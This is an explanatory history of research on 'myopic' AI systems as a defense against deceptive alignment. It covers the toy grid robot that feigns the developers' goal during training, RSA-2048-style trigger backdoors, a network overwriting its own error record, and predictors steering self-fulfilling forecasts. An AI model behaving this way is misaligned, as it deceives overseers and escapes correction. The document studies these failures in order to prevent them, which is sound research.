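# Myopia in AI alignment: attempts to define and verify short-sighted cognition, 2019–2026

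## What a short-sighted AI system is and why it might be safer

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In this field, a myopic, or short-sighted, system is one that chooses whatever is best for the current action, or for a longer unit such as the current task, and gives no weight to later outcomes. For most purposes this is a defect, since a system that never prepares for anything will do many jobs badly. From 2019, though, some alignment researchers became interested in building myopic systems deliberately. They worried, among other failures, about a model that behaves well only until its developers stop checking, and that behavior seems to require giving something up now for a later gain. They hoped to define myopia precisely enough that someone could inspect a trained model and confirm that it was myopic.

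### Rewards, episodes and discounting

The word "myopic" has an exact meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, describe the basic loop. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can in total. Many tasks break into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze, and each episode begins independently of how the last one ended. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At time t the agent picks the action that maximizes the expected value of

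R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call the agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes farsighted.

Their example of a can-collecting robot shows a drawback of short-sightedness. When its battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to base to recharge. Recharging earns no immediate reward, so if waiting brings in even an occasional can, a robot with γ = 0 will never recharge.

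Alignment researchers often define myopia relative to an episode, the set of actions that share one reward in training, rather than a single step. A chess program that sacrifices a bishop to win twenty moves later plans beyond a single step, but it is still myopic by this definition if it gives no weight to the next game.

### A goal of the model's own

The discount factor describes the score developers use in training, but the trained model may not optimize for that score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this worry. Training searches for settings of a neural network that score well. The resulting network may simply react to its inputs, or it may itself search through options and rank them by some internal standard, as a planning program does. The paper calls the second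 kind of network a mesa-optimizer, and its internal standard may differ from the score used in training.

In their example, developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. They then move the agent to mazes with blue doors and other objects that are red. An agent that learned to seek doors and one that learned to seek red things would behave the same in training but differently in the new mazes.

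In the essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of that paper, made this point by distinguishing the reward given in training from the utility that the trained model itself pursues. Mikulik argued that the two cannot be the same, because the model picks each action without access to the reward for it. The training algorithm uses the reward afterwards to adjust the model between actions. At best, the model has an accurate internal representation of the reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for replication, yet people care about families and legacies and mostly not about replication as such, or gamete donation would be far more popular. Mikulik used "utility" loosely, without claiming that trained models maximize a tidy mathematical function.

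### Deception as a kind of saving

The gap between reward and utility leads to deceptive alignment, the failure that myopia was meant to prevent, in which a model behaves well in training because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with a toy case on a three-by-three grid. The developers want a robot to reach corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. It will go through two training episodes and then three deployment episodes. In training, any trip to B causes the training process to replace the robot's goal with A. In deployment, nothing modifies the robot. The robot knows all of this. If it heads for B straight away, it gets there once and then loses the goal, whereas if it goes to A in both training episodes, it can reach B in all three deployment episodes. The robot therefore achieves its own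 goal more often by pretending to share the developers' goal during training.

The example has no discount factor. If the robot instead weights each later episode by a further factor of γ, an immediate trip to B is worth 1 and the patient plan is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, so the patient plan is better only when γ is above roughly 0.68. A bigger prize in deployment lowers that threshold, and a big enough prize brings it arbitrarily close to zero, but at γ = 0 the robot goes straight to B however big the prize is.

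The central argument for myopia is that this sort of deception gives up something now to get something later, so an agent that never makes that trade has no reason to deceive. Researchers wanted the agent to give the future a weight of exactly zero because a merely impatient agent could still deceive if the later gain were large enough.

Hubinger and colleagues had already included far-sightedness among their conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have a goal that extends across training updates, understand that training is selecting it for something, and expect the threat of modification to end. They wrote that a model that fails the first condition "will just always defect", meaning that it openly pursues its own goal from the start.

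That is the appeal of myopia, though it sounds alarming. A myopic robot with the wrong goal walks to B in the first episode, in front of its developers, and training corrects it. But myopia only removes the motive for hiding a wrong goal and does not make the goal right. The agent that learned to seek red things passed training without hiding anything, because no training maze separated redness from doors.

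### Why short-sighted training is not enough

Developers control the reward, so an obvious way to get a myopic model is myopic training, which reinforces each action based only on its immediate or near-term reward. But the safety argument requires myopic cognition, meaning that the trained model gives no weight to gains beyond the present step or episode when it makes decisions. Xu and Hubinger (2021) argued in *Open Problems with Myopia* that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it.

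The grid robot example shows why. Suppose the developers score each episode separately and give full marks for reaching A. The patient robot goes to A in both training episodes and earns full marks. So does a robot that likes A and cares about nothing past the current episode. Because their scores are identical, the scoring doesn't distinguish the two robots or push either one to change, however short-sighted it is.

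Myopic training may still help. Hubinger and colleagues thought that goals extending across updates would most plausibly arise where the training setup encourages them, for instance where actions have permanent consequences from one episode to the next and a good score requires planning for them. Scoring each episode alone removes that incentive. Nobody could say how much this lowers the chance of a far-sighted model, which is why the hope of verifying myopia by inspecting a model's internals mattered so much. A verifier would need a definition to check against, and Xu and Hubinger conceded that it was unclear what exactly myopic cognition is. The only version they could state precisely was time-limited myopia, in which the agent has a discount factor of zero.

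### The button

Xu and Hubinger devised an environment with a single button that an agent can choose to press. Pressing it gives the agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. They assume the agent is a reward-maximizer, meaning its utility equals the reward it gets. This sets aside the problem of wrong goals and isolates the question of how far ahead the agent looks.

Pressing the button gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. For an agent that weights the next episode by γ, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ and not pressing is worth 0, so it presses if γ is below 0.1. A time-limited myopic agent gives the next episode no weight, so it presses. For a far-sighted agent with γ near 1, pressing is worth about −9, so it does not press.

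The desired behavior is to press every time, even though an agent that does so collects −9 in every episode after the first, while one that never presses collects 0. Xu and Hubinger compare the choice to the marshmallow test, in which a child who resists one sweet now gets more later, except that they want the child who takes the sweet immediately. Like deception, refraining gives up reward now for more later, so an agent that reliably presses would not make the trade that deception requires.

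One reader objected that an action in one episode shouldn't change the reward in another, since reinforcement learning treats episodes as independent. Hubinger replied that the example was meant to break this independence. When actions can't affect later episodes, a far-sighted agent behaves just like a myopic one. The test isn't conclusive, though, because under some ways of reasoning even an agent with a discount factor of zero may not press the button.

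### What a myopic agent could be for

Two proposals by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a system that never plans past the present episode could still be capable enough to be worth building. Much of the later discussion takes these proposals for granted.

In 2014 Christiano described approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It does not aim at an outcome in the world. The overseer looks ahead and gives higher ratings to actions that seem likely to turn out well, so the agent can serve long-term ends while considering only the rating of its next action. MONA, a training method that Google DeepMind published in 2025, puts a version of this division of labor into practice. The overseer's judgment limits what an approval-directed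 agent can achieve. For example, an approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when the overseer is wrong.

The other proposal, from 2016, is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that same person would answer if they had the machine to consult. The person is then consulting a copy of themselves, who consults another copy, and so on down an endless tree. Nobody can build this, but Christiano offered it as a precise stand-in for a human's considered judgment, and other researchers adopted it as a target for an AI system to imitate.

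Imitation suits a myopic agent well because the agent can try to match the human on each answer separately. Xu and Hubinger use a myopic imitator as their standard example. It would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later, for instance by giving a human a simple plan because someone following it is easier to copy. They acknowledge that this guarantees little. A myopic imitator could still guess wrong and cause a catastrophe, for example if it watches someone buy paperclips, concludes that humans acquire paperclips and starts converting the universe into them.

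### How to read a causal diagram

Several attempts to define myopia use causal influence diagrams. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) sets out the conventions. A rectangle marks a decision, and an octagon, or in other papers a diamond, marks utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximize. Circles mark chance nodes, which cover everything else. A solid arrow means that changing the first item can change the second, and a dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent sees the first item before choosing.

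Their running example is a program that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. A solid arrow runs from calorie intake, the decision, to fitness, the utility. Physical activity also affects fitness, but the program cannot observe it. The program can observe the user's step count, which depends on physical activity, so a dotted arrow runs from step count to the decision.

An agent might have a reason to influence anything on a path of solid arrows from its decision to its utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) diagrams a system that chooses posts to maximize a user's clicks. One arrow goes directly from posts to clicks, and another path goes through the user's opinions. Because of that second path, the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions to get more clicks, which its designers never wanted.

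In such a diagram, the decision about the button has two arrows leaving it, one to this episode's reward and one to the next episode's reward. Both rewards are utility nodes for a far-sighted agent, but for a time-limited myopic agent the second is a chance node, which is not part of the agent's objective. Later proposals explored another way to represent short-sightedness, in which the utility nodes stay the same but the agent reasons as if some of the arrows did not exist.

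### Playing against a copy

Researchers disagree about what an agent should do with such a diagram, and the disagreement matters for myopia. The standard test is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

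Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best causal effects. Formally, she maximizes E[U | do(D = d)], where "do" means setting the decision from outside and tracing only what follows from it. In a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, her choice has no effect on what the twin does, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 either way. She therefore defects, her twin does too, and each leaves with $1,000.

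An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the action d that maximizes E[U | D = d], which is the action she would most like to learn she had taken. Learning that she cooperated would be strong evidence that her twin cooperated too, so she cooperates and both become millionaires.

Functional decision theory also recommends cooperation, but for a different reason. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises the theory as choosing how you would like all instances of your decision function to behave. The agent and her twin compute the same function, so both cooperate if it outputs "cooperate", and she picks the output with that in mind.

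Functional decision theory is updateless, like the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the best overall policy and does not revise that choice based on what it later observes. Suppose a reliable predictor sets out two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expects that the agent, on seeing the million, will leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory and sees both boxes full takes both, since the money is already there. An updateless agent takes only the million, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the box full.

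These cases are mostly puzzles for humans, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that AI systems are different because other agents can duplicate or inspect their code and weights. A model that faces the button in two consecutive episodes is interacting with something very close to a copy of itself, and a discount factor of zero does not determine how it should reason about what that copy will do.

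## 2019: Short sight proposed as a property to check, and the first definitions

In 2019, Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper that described deceptive alignment, proposed that developers verify myopia by inspecting a model's internals. The proposal grew out of the wider question of what a developer could check before release to rule out disastrous behavior afterwards. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, spent that autumn trying to work out exactly what an inspector would look for.

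### What testing cannot rule out

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger considered a model that performs well in training but would do something terrible on some input it has not yet encountered. Hubinger asked how developers could ensure that such a model always behaves "acceptably", a term borrowed from Paul Christiano. This is a lower bar than behaving well, since honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting are both acceptable. Acceptability might include corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let people correct the system or shut it down. It might also include myopia.

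Developers can penalize unacceptable behavior in training, but a clean training record is weak evidence about deployment. Suppose a model misbehaves at random, with the same unknown probability at every step. An observer who initially considers every probability equally likely, and then sees n training steps without an incident, should put the chance of at least one incident in m deployment steps at m/(n + m + 1). After a million clean training steps, the chance of an incident in a million deployment steps is still about one half. A clean record is strong evidence of safety only if deployment is far shorter than training and the inputs in both come from the same distribution.

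A deceptive model is harder to catch because it can misbehave selectively. Hubinger repeated Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A model could behave well until two numbers whose product is RSA-2048 appear in its input. The model can check for this with one multiplication, but testers cannot produce such an input without factoring the number. If someone eventually publishes the factors, they could appear in the model's input and trigger the misbehavior. A cruder model could behave well until its input contains a date later than any in its training data.

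Christiano's solution was to have the tester describe a dangerous input rather than produce it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely that situation is to arise in deployment and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. Hubinger's overseer was an "amplified" version of the model, meaning humans working with the model's help. The overseer can't run the model on a description, so it has to infer how the model would behave from the model's internal workings.

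### Something an overseer could find

In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Hubinger (2019) asked for the "easiest-to-train-and-verify property" that would make every high-scoring model with that property safe. The post distinguishes behavioral properties, which concern what a model does, from mechanistic properties, which concern how it works. Confirming a behavioral property requires testing every input, whereas an overseer can in principle confirm a mechanistic property by inspection alone.

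Hubinger first considered verifying Christiano's version of corrigibility, in which the agent respects people's short-term preferences, including those about how to modify it. An overseer would have to find the part of the model that refers to what people want and confirm that it refers to the right thing. If the reference is slightly off, the model only looks corrigible. Christiano hoped that an agent with a roughly correct reference would improve it, since people would want the agent to understand them better. But Wei Dai asked what "short-term preferences" were, and how anyone could verify that a model had learned only those. For instance, a person may not recognize something as a valuable resource, and so have no preference about acquiring it. Hubinger conceded in the discussion that no existing definition of this kind of corrigibility gave an overseer enough to check.

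Myopia looked easier to check because the check doesn't require specifying what people want. Hubinger described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it. He assumed that any competitive model would run an internal search over a world model, a representation of how things work and what the agent's actions would lead to. In a myopic agent, that search would have a stop-gradient somewhere in the world model.

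Hubinger credited the analogy to the researcher Scott Garrabrant. Training a neural network involves calculating the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the score would change if each part of the network changed slightly. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as constant in that calculation, even though it changes. The myopic agent's search would likewise treat everything beyond the current question as constant. The agent might know that today's answer affects tomorrow, but it would not choose an answer for that reason.

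The overseer would therefore have to locate the search, the world model and the objective, and then check that no later consequence of an answer factors into the choice of answer. This would be difficult, and it assumes that the model has these parts and that they can be cleanly separated.

Training must also be able to find models with this feature. Hubinger argued that they may be fairly common, because any agent that wants to get things done in the world already has one stop-gradient, which keeps it from changing the world just to make its beliefs true. Someone who expects a shop to be open and finds it shut changes the expectation rather than breaking in.

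A further difficulty, which Hubinger called "forwarding the guarantee", is that a myopic model might search for a policy, such as a program to carry out some task, and settle on one that plans years ahead. Hubinger suggested that the overseer could also check that the model requires the same stop-gradient in any policy it produces. The post on adversarial training adds that a model that is honest now might become deceptive with more time to think or with new information, which the overseer would also have to rule out.

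Hubinger wrote that besides myopia, developers would still need a task that is safe to do well, such as imitating a human who can consult the model, and a method, such as adversarial training, for catching ordinary wrong goals.

The plan called for checking models early. In a later comment, Hubinger wrote that if someone hands you an arbitrary model and asks whether it is deceptive, "you've already lost", since the model may be trying to fool you. But a model has to stop being myopic before it can become deceptive, so an overseer who checks for myopia throughout training could catch the change while the model still has no reason to hide anything. If something did go wrong, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests using an older, trusted version of the model to search back through training for the step where the problem appeared, and retraining from just before it. Nobody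 had the tools to inspect a model this way in 2019, and the plan stalled within a few years.

### "The wrong shape"

The alignment researcher Alex Turner commented under the corrigibility post that myopia "feels like it has the wrong shape". Turner thought a deceptive model cooperates at first because this gives it more power to pursue its goal later. Turner proposed verifying instead that the model penalizes itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. Such an agent could still plan ahead, so Turner expected it to lose less capability than a myopic one. Turner was unsure whether the property would carry over to other agents the model might build.

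By pretending to share the developers' goal, the grid robot gets three trips to its preferred corner instead of one. A penalty worth more than two trips would cancel this advantage without making the robot indifferent to the future. But a penalty worth one trip would leave the deception in place, and a very large one might stop the robot from doing any useful preparation. In the discussion, David Krueger raised the problem that someone would have to tune this trade-off correctly. Turner replied that the tuning needed only a rough lower bound on how much more impact a catastrophe has than a reasonable plan, and a rough idea of how much a reasonable plan can achieve.

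Hubinger replied that the answer depends on the system's job. For a system that learns human values and acts on them in the world, myopia would greatly reduce capability, and Turner's proposal might be better. For a system that imitates a human who can consult it, myopia helps. A far-sighted imitator would benefit from making the human easier to predict later. It could, for instance, return a blank page at every consultation, so that in future it only has to predict an unaided human. A myopic imitator tries only to match the human on the present question, and the result approximates HCH, the endless tree of consultations that Christiano described. Hubinger added that without verification, a capable model might only be pretending to be myopic.

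Demski agreed with Turner about the shape, but for a different reason. An agent that looks only one second ahead might still use up everything on Earth in the first half second if doing so served its goal in the remaining half, so Demski asked how short the horizon would have to be. Demski preferred to work on giving systems the right goals. Altering a utility function to remove the motive for trouble seemed to Demski too much like locking an AI in a box, because both require the designer to foresee how something smarter will get around an obstacle. Turner thought this judgment was premature because nobody yet understood why the incentives for catastrophe arise.

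Hubinger's reply answers the complaint about capability, but only for systems that imitate or answer questions. Demski's one-second agent is a problem for any myopic system that has goals about the world, because the agent is dangerous even though it never gives up anything now for a gain after its horizon. Requiring a short horizon does not exclude that agent, so a definition that made myopia safe would have to require something more.

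### Ignoring some effects and not others

Demski addressed how to define myopia in *Partial Agency* (2019). The post suggests that Hubinger's myopia and Garrabrant's stop-gradients belong to a wider phenomenon, which Demski had been calling "directionality". A full agent optimizes through every effect of its actions, while a partial agent ignores some of them.

One of Demski's examples is the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others are doing. Demski writes it as

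a* = argmax over a of f(a, a*)

Here f is the player's payoff. The player's strategy affects it directly, through a, and indirectly, through a*, because the other players know the strategy and respond to it. The player searches for the best a while holding a* fixed, as if the others' responses could not change. At equilibrium, the best a equals a*.

This can matter a lot, for example when two stalls sell bread on the same street. If the first stall brings *a* crates and the second brings *r*, each crate sells for 12 − *a* − *r* dollars, so the first stall earns *a*(12 − *a* − *r*) dollars. The second stall's owner knows the first stall's habits and always brings the number of crates that earns the second stall the most, *r* = (12 − *a*)/2.

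If the first stall is a full optimizer, it takes into account that its rival will bring less bread when the first stall brings more. With the rival's response included, the first stall earns a(12 − a)/2, which is highest at a = 6. The rival then brings 3 crates, the price is $3 and the first stall earns $18.

A stop-gradient optimizer treats r as a constant each time it calculates an adjustment. It calculates that its earnings change at a rate of 12 − 2a − r for each extra crate, and it stops adjusting when that rate is zero. Given the rival's response, this happens at a = 4. The rival also brings 4 crates, the price is $4 and the first stall earns $16.

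At a = 4, bringing slightly more bread would raise the first stall's earnings at a rate of $2 per crate, entirely because the rival would cut back. The stop-gradient optimizer ignores that effect. If it starts at 6 crates, it calculates that extra bread would lower its earnings at a rate of $3 per crate, so it cuts back step by step to 4. By its calculation, each step is an improvement, but its earnings fall from $18 to $16.

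Both optimizers in this example maximize the same day's takings and count every dollar equally, so no discount factor can describe the difference between them. Unlike discounting, which changes how much an agent values a result, a stop-gradient changes which ways of reaching the result the agent considers when it chooses.

The two can still lead to the same behavior. An agent with a discount factor of zero presses Xu and Hubinger's button. So does an agent that values both episodes' rewards fully but has a stop-gradient between the button and the next episode. It treats the next reward as a fixed amount R, so it compares 1 + R for pressing with R for not pressing. In a causal influence diagram, this agent keeps both utility nodes but ignores the arrow from the button to the next episode.

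Demski saw the same pattern in causal decision theory, which ignores what an action reveals about the choices of similar agents. Decision theorists often want to remove such limits, for example so that an agent will cooperate with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma, while safety researchers often want to add them so that an agent will not interfere with its own off switch. Demski had mostly been interested in removing them, and had assumed that capable agents would tend toward full agency whatever their designers did. In *Partial Agency*, he set that view aside and asked why partial agency is so common.

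### Where the credit goes

Demski's tentative answer was that ordinary learning produces partial agents by default. Suppose a neural network is learning from examples to answer a series of questions, and it could add 0.1 to its error on the first question in a way that makes the second easier and reduces the error there by 1.0. This would lower the total error by 0.9, but training evaluates each answer only by that answer's own error. On the first question, training weakens the parts of the network that made the sacrifice. On the second, it strengthens the parts that produced the good answer, whether or not they contributed to the sacrifice. Demski compared those parts to parasites that enjoy the benefit without doing the work. Over time, parts that don't make the sacrifice tend to win out.

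Reinforcement learning that tracks rewards across time can pass credit from a later success back to the earlier action that made it possible. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) extends this idea to the general problem of deciding which of many past decisions deserve credit or blame for a result. Demski also found this problem in politics, where voters judge candidates by their records.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes a split in the history of classifier systems, an early kind of learning program made up of many simple rules. John Holland's original design assigned credit locally. Under a scheme called the bucket brigade, a successful rule passed some of its credit back to the rules that had acted just before it. A rule that sacrificed its own reward could survive only if later rules passed enough credit back to it. The rival "Pittsburgh" approach evolved whole sets of rules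 and selected each set by its overall performance. This removed the need to divide credit among rules, but the system no longer learned as it went.

A commenter called Ofer argued that evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary the best performers in a population of models, would favor a model that does badly now in order to do well later. Demski answered that this works if developers can restart the environment and test each candidate separately. But when the candidates share one stream of events, he said, a model that makes later questions easier also makes them easier for its competitors, so it gains no advantage from having done badly earlier. Ofer accepted the point and withdrew the argument.

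Other objections were harder to answer. Hubinger pointed out that a far-sighted model could get through such training if it discounted the future or was being deceptive. Far-sighted models might also be simpler, since it is odd for an optimizer to ignore some of its effects, and training may favor simpler models. Demski suggested considering the limit of unlimited training, where any model that gives up reward to manipulate should eventually lose out. That helps with the theory, but developers have to use models that have had only finite training.

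Wei Dai found a gap between myopia and directionality. A network might acquire the goal of lowering the number in the computer's memory that records its error. If it became capable enough, it could produce an output that exploits a software flaw, take over the computer and overwrite that number. A short horizon would not prevent this, because the network would get the whole benefit on the current question. Hubinger thought such a goal was unlikely to arise, because representing it would require a complicated model of the machine the network runs on. Demski accepted that the two ideas were not equivalent and that myopia was probably the weaker condition.

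Rohin Shah traced partial agency to the way learning algorithms treat each piece of data as independent of the rest. Demski disagreed, citing Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis and does not assume independence. Even there, a hypothesis that sacrifices accuracy to make the future more predictable loses weight relative to its competitors, which can predict the easier future just as well without having sacrificed accuracy. Shah also doubted that partial agency would last, because a model that can reason and has the goal of maximizing some simple function of the history of the world should notice what it is leaving out and become a fuller agent. Demski replied that the incentives hold only while the rules of the game stay intact, and did not claim that they solve the problem of models with goals of their own.

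### Weights for every reward

In October 2019 Demski tried to define myopia. The exchange with Shah had shown that *Partial Agency* conflated two limits, one on remembering the past and one on looking ahead. An agent that plays separate episodes has both limits, but a program that predicts the next item in a sequence may use everything it has seen while aiming only to get the next item right.

Demski's proposal gives each decision its own set of weights, where f_n(i) is the weight on reward i when the agent makes decision n. An agent is myopic if these weights cannot be written as a function of i alone. The weight on a given reward then depends on which decision the agent is making, so its decisions do not all serve one fixed objective.

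| Type of agent | Weight that decision n gives to reward i | Myopic on this definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Episodic myopia | 1 if i and n are in the same episode, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 1/(1 + i − n) for present and later rewards | Yes |
| Exponential discounting | cⁱ, with c between 0 and 1 | No |
| Self-defeating | 1 if i = n, −1 if i = n − 1, otherwise 0 | Yes |

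Exponential discounting is the ordinary kind, with a discount factor of c. An agent using it may care less about later rewards, but its preference between two future rewards never changes as they get closer. A hyperbolic discounter's preference can reverse. If it can have either 10 points at step 5 or 15 points at step 6, then at step 0 it values the options at 10/6 (about 1.7) and 15/7 (about 2.1), so it plans to wait for the 15. At step 5, it values them at 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10.

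This definition captures a kind of inconsistency, but it doesn't ensure safety, because a hyperbolic discounter counts as myopic and can still be deceptive. Suppose the grid robot has hyperbolic weights and deployment lasts five episodes instead of three. Going straight to its preferred corner is worth 1, while pretending for two episodes and then making five trips is worth 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7, or about 1.09, so the robot pretends. An exponential discounter with c = 0.5 is not myopic on this definition, but it never pretends in this setting, because even an endless deployment would be worth only 0.5 to it. Hubinger commented that checking models for safety called for something much closer to absolute myopia.

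Demski pointed out that absolute myopia has a problem too, because some predictions affect whether they come true. A predictor that optimizes only its current score can choose the self-fulfilling prediction that scores best. Absolute myopia allows this because the predictor sacrifices none of its score on the current question. A stop-gradient between the prediction and the outcome would forbid it, but Demski's weights cannot express one, because they specify only which rewards count toward a decision, not how the decision may influence those rewards. Demski explored such predictors in a short story about a machine called Predict-O-Matic, published the same week.

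An agent's choices can also be inconsistent over time even when its discount weights are consistent. Newcomb's problem, which is the predictor's two-box puzzle with the larger box closed, gives an example. The agent again does better if the predictor expects it to leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose an agent with exponential discounting, and so with consistent weights, faces this problem many times at long intervals. Each time, it may take both boxes, because a reputation for leaving the $1,000 would benefit it only in the distant future. Yet it would gladly bind itself to leave the $1,000 on all later occasions.

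In Demski's other candidate definition, myopia is the refusal of certain Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave at least one party better off and none worse off. The parties here are the agent's separate decisions, each with its own weights. The button is close to an example, since an absolutely myopic agent presses it even though every episode after the first would go better if the agent never pressed it. The definition also covers a predictor that passes up a profitable self-fulfilling prediction. Demski still found it unsatisfying because it describes only what a myopic agent fails to do, not what the agent is trying to achieve.

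Neither candidate accounts for learning. An agent must learn what situation it is in before it can take or refuse an improvement, so a definition would have to describe how the agent behaves after it has learned enough. Demski conjectured that no learning system can be set up to eventually take every Pareto improvement. But Demski also saw a reason to doubt the conjecture, since a system able to modify itself would often benefit from making itself more consistent.

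Both candidates also depend on the agent's decision theory. If an agent's successive decisions cooperate with one another, as twins can in a prisoner's dilemma, the agent will act far-sightedly even though each decision is short-sighted. Demski noted that myopia therefore requires a decision theory that does not cooperate in such cases, and that this "could present difficulties".

### Leaving out the consequences

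Hubinger thought all of this still failed to distinguish between objectives that concern the state of the world, the agent's own experience and the agent's output. An agent that cares about the world slides too easily into full agency, however short its horizon. An agent that cares about its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself having the experiences it wants. Hubinger wanted an objective that concerns only the output, not its effects. If the agent does not consider at all how its output will affect the world, Hubinger wrote, "then I think you might be safe."

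This condition is much stricter than requiring a short horizon. It excludes Demski's one-second agent, which has a use for the world's resources only because its objective concerns what happens in the world. It also fits the imitator Hubinger had in mind, whose objective is to produce the answer a human would give. A predictor that meets the condition can still make a self-fulfilling prediction by accident. Hubinger was not very concerned about that, provided the predictor was only trying to predict well and had no hidden purpose in choosing one such prediction over another.

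Demski saw a loophole, which was that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs by scoring each output by its expected results. For example, a program that translates novels could score each candidate translation by how closely it matches what a human translator would write, or by how many copies it is likely to sell. Both scores are functions of the output. Demski supposed that Hubinger meant to allow only sufficiently simple functions.

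Hubinger agreed that the loophole was real but did not think simplicity was the right test. The requirement was for "a function of the output that doesn't go through the consequences of said output", so myopia depends on how the model arrives at its score. Suppose two translation programs ranked every candidate identically, one by comparing it with human work and the other by forecasting sales. Only the first would count as myopic, and an overseer would have to examine their internal workings to tell them apart, because no test of their behavior could. The overseer would also need a rule for deciding which parts of a calculation count as consequences. This is not obvious even for an imitator, because the human it imitates thinks about consequences all the time. Lonely causal decision theory, proposed in 2021, was an attempt to supply such a rule.

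Another commenter noted that "output" also needs a careful definition. If it means the physical state of some memory cells, then an objective about the output is just another objective about the world. The commenter suggested defining the output by the program's code instead, in the way that a mathematical function has a value whether or not any machine computes it.

One reader complained to Demski that they had "no idea what you mean by myopia" and were more confused after reading the attempt to define it. About five months later, Demski replied that the word had been a label for a cluster of related ideas, and that any definition so far, including Demski's own, was probably too hasty.

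## 2019–2020: Predictors that influence what they predict

Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Inflation forecasts affect what people buy, and a forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money. A predictor whose forecasts have such effects can raise its score by describing the world more accurately or by making the world easier to predict. A system trained only to predict looks like a natural candidate for a myopic AI, since its job is to get the current answer right, but Demski had pointed out that even an absolutely myopic predictor can use the second method.

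### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company with a machine that learns to predict anything. The staff argue about what it will do as people come to rely on it. An intern notices that some questions have several answers that would each come true if the machine gave them, so the machine must somehow choose between them. A mathematician replies that ordinary learning just moves each prediction closer to what was observed last time, without comparing the possible answers. This may lead to a self-fulfilling prediction, but the predictions may also go in circles forever. An economist compares the parts of the machine to traders in a prediction market, who profit by foreseeing what others miss, so a trader who can influence events has a reason to cause surprises.

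The economist's mechanism works in the opposite direction from the other two, because it makes the world harder to predict for everyone except the part that caused the surprise. Demski did not particularly trust this argument, and later explained that he meant the ending partly to show that none of the characters had got it right.

### Drifting into a bank run, or causing one

A predictor can land on a self-fulfilling prediction by accident or steer toward one because of its effects. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that shows the difference. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a chance of p, the true chance becomes

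f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once published. They are fixed points, meaning that f(p) = p. Suppose the newspaper scores each forecast as 1 minus twice the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The expected scores are then:

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
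| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI that forecasts bank runs by repeating the frequency it observed after its previous forecast will drift. If its first forecast is 50%, the next two are 47.6% and 44.6%, and it eventually settles at 10%. If its first forecast is 70%, the next is 71.8%, and it eventually settles at 90%. The bank and its customers are the same in both cases, so the first forecast determines whether a run becomes unlikely or very likely, although the AI never aimed at either result.

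An AI that compares forecasts by their expected scores, including their effects on readers, will publish 100%. This overstates the probability, but the AI loses less from the inaccuracy than it gains from making the outcome nearly certain. With a stop-gradient between forecast and outcome, the AI would instead treat the resulting 94.6% probability as given, lower its forecast to match, and continue down to 90%. It would not go from there to 10%. A stop-gradient therefore keeps the AI from choosing forecasts for their effect on the outcome, but its forecasts still shift in response to the effects of earlier ones.

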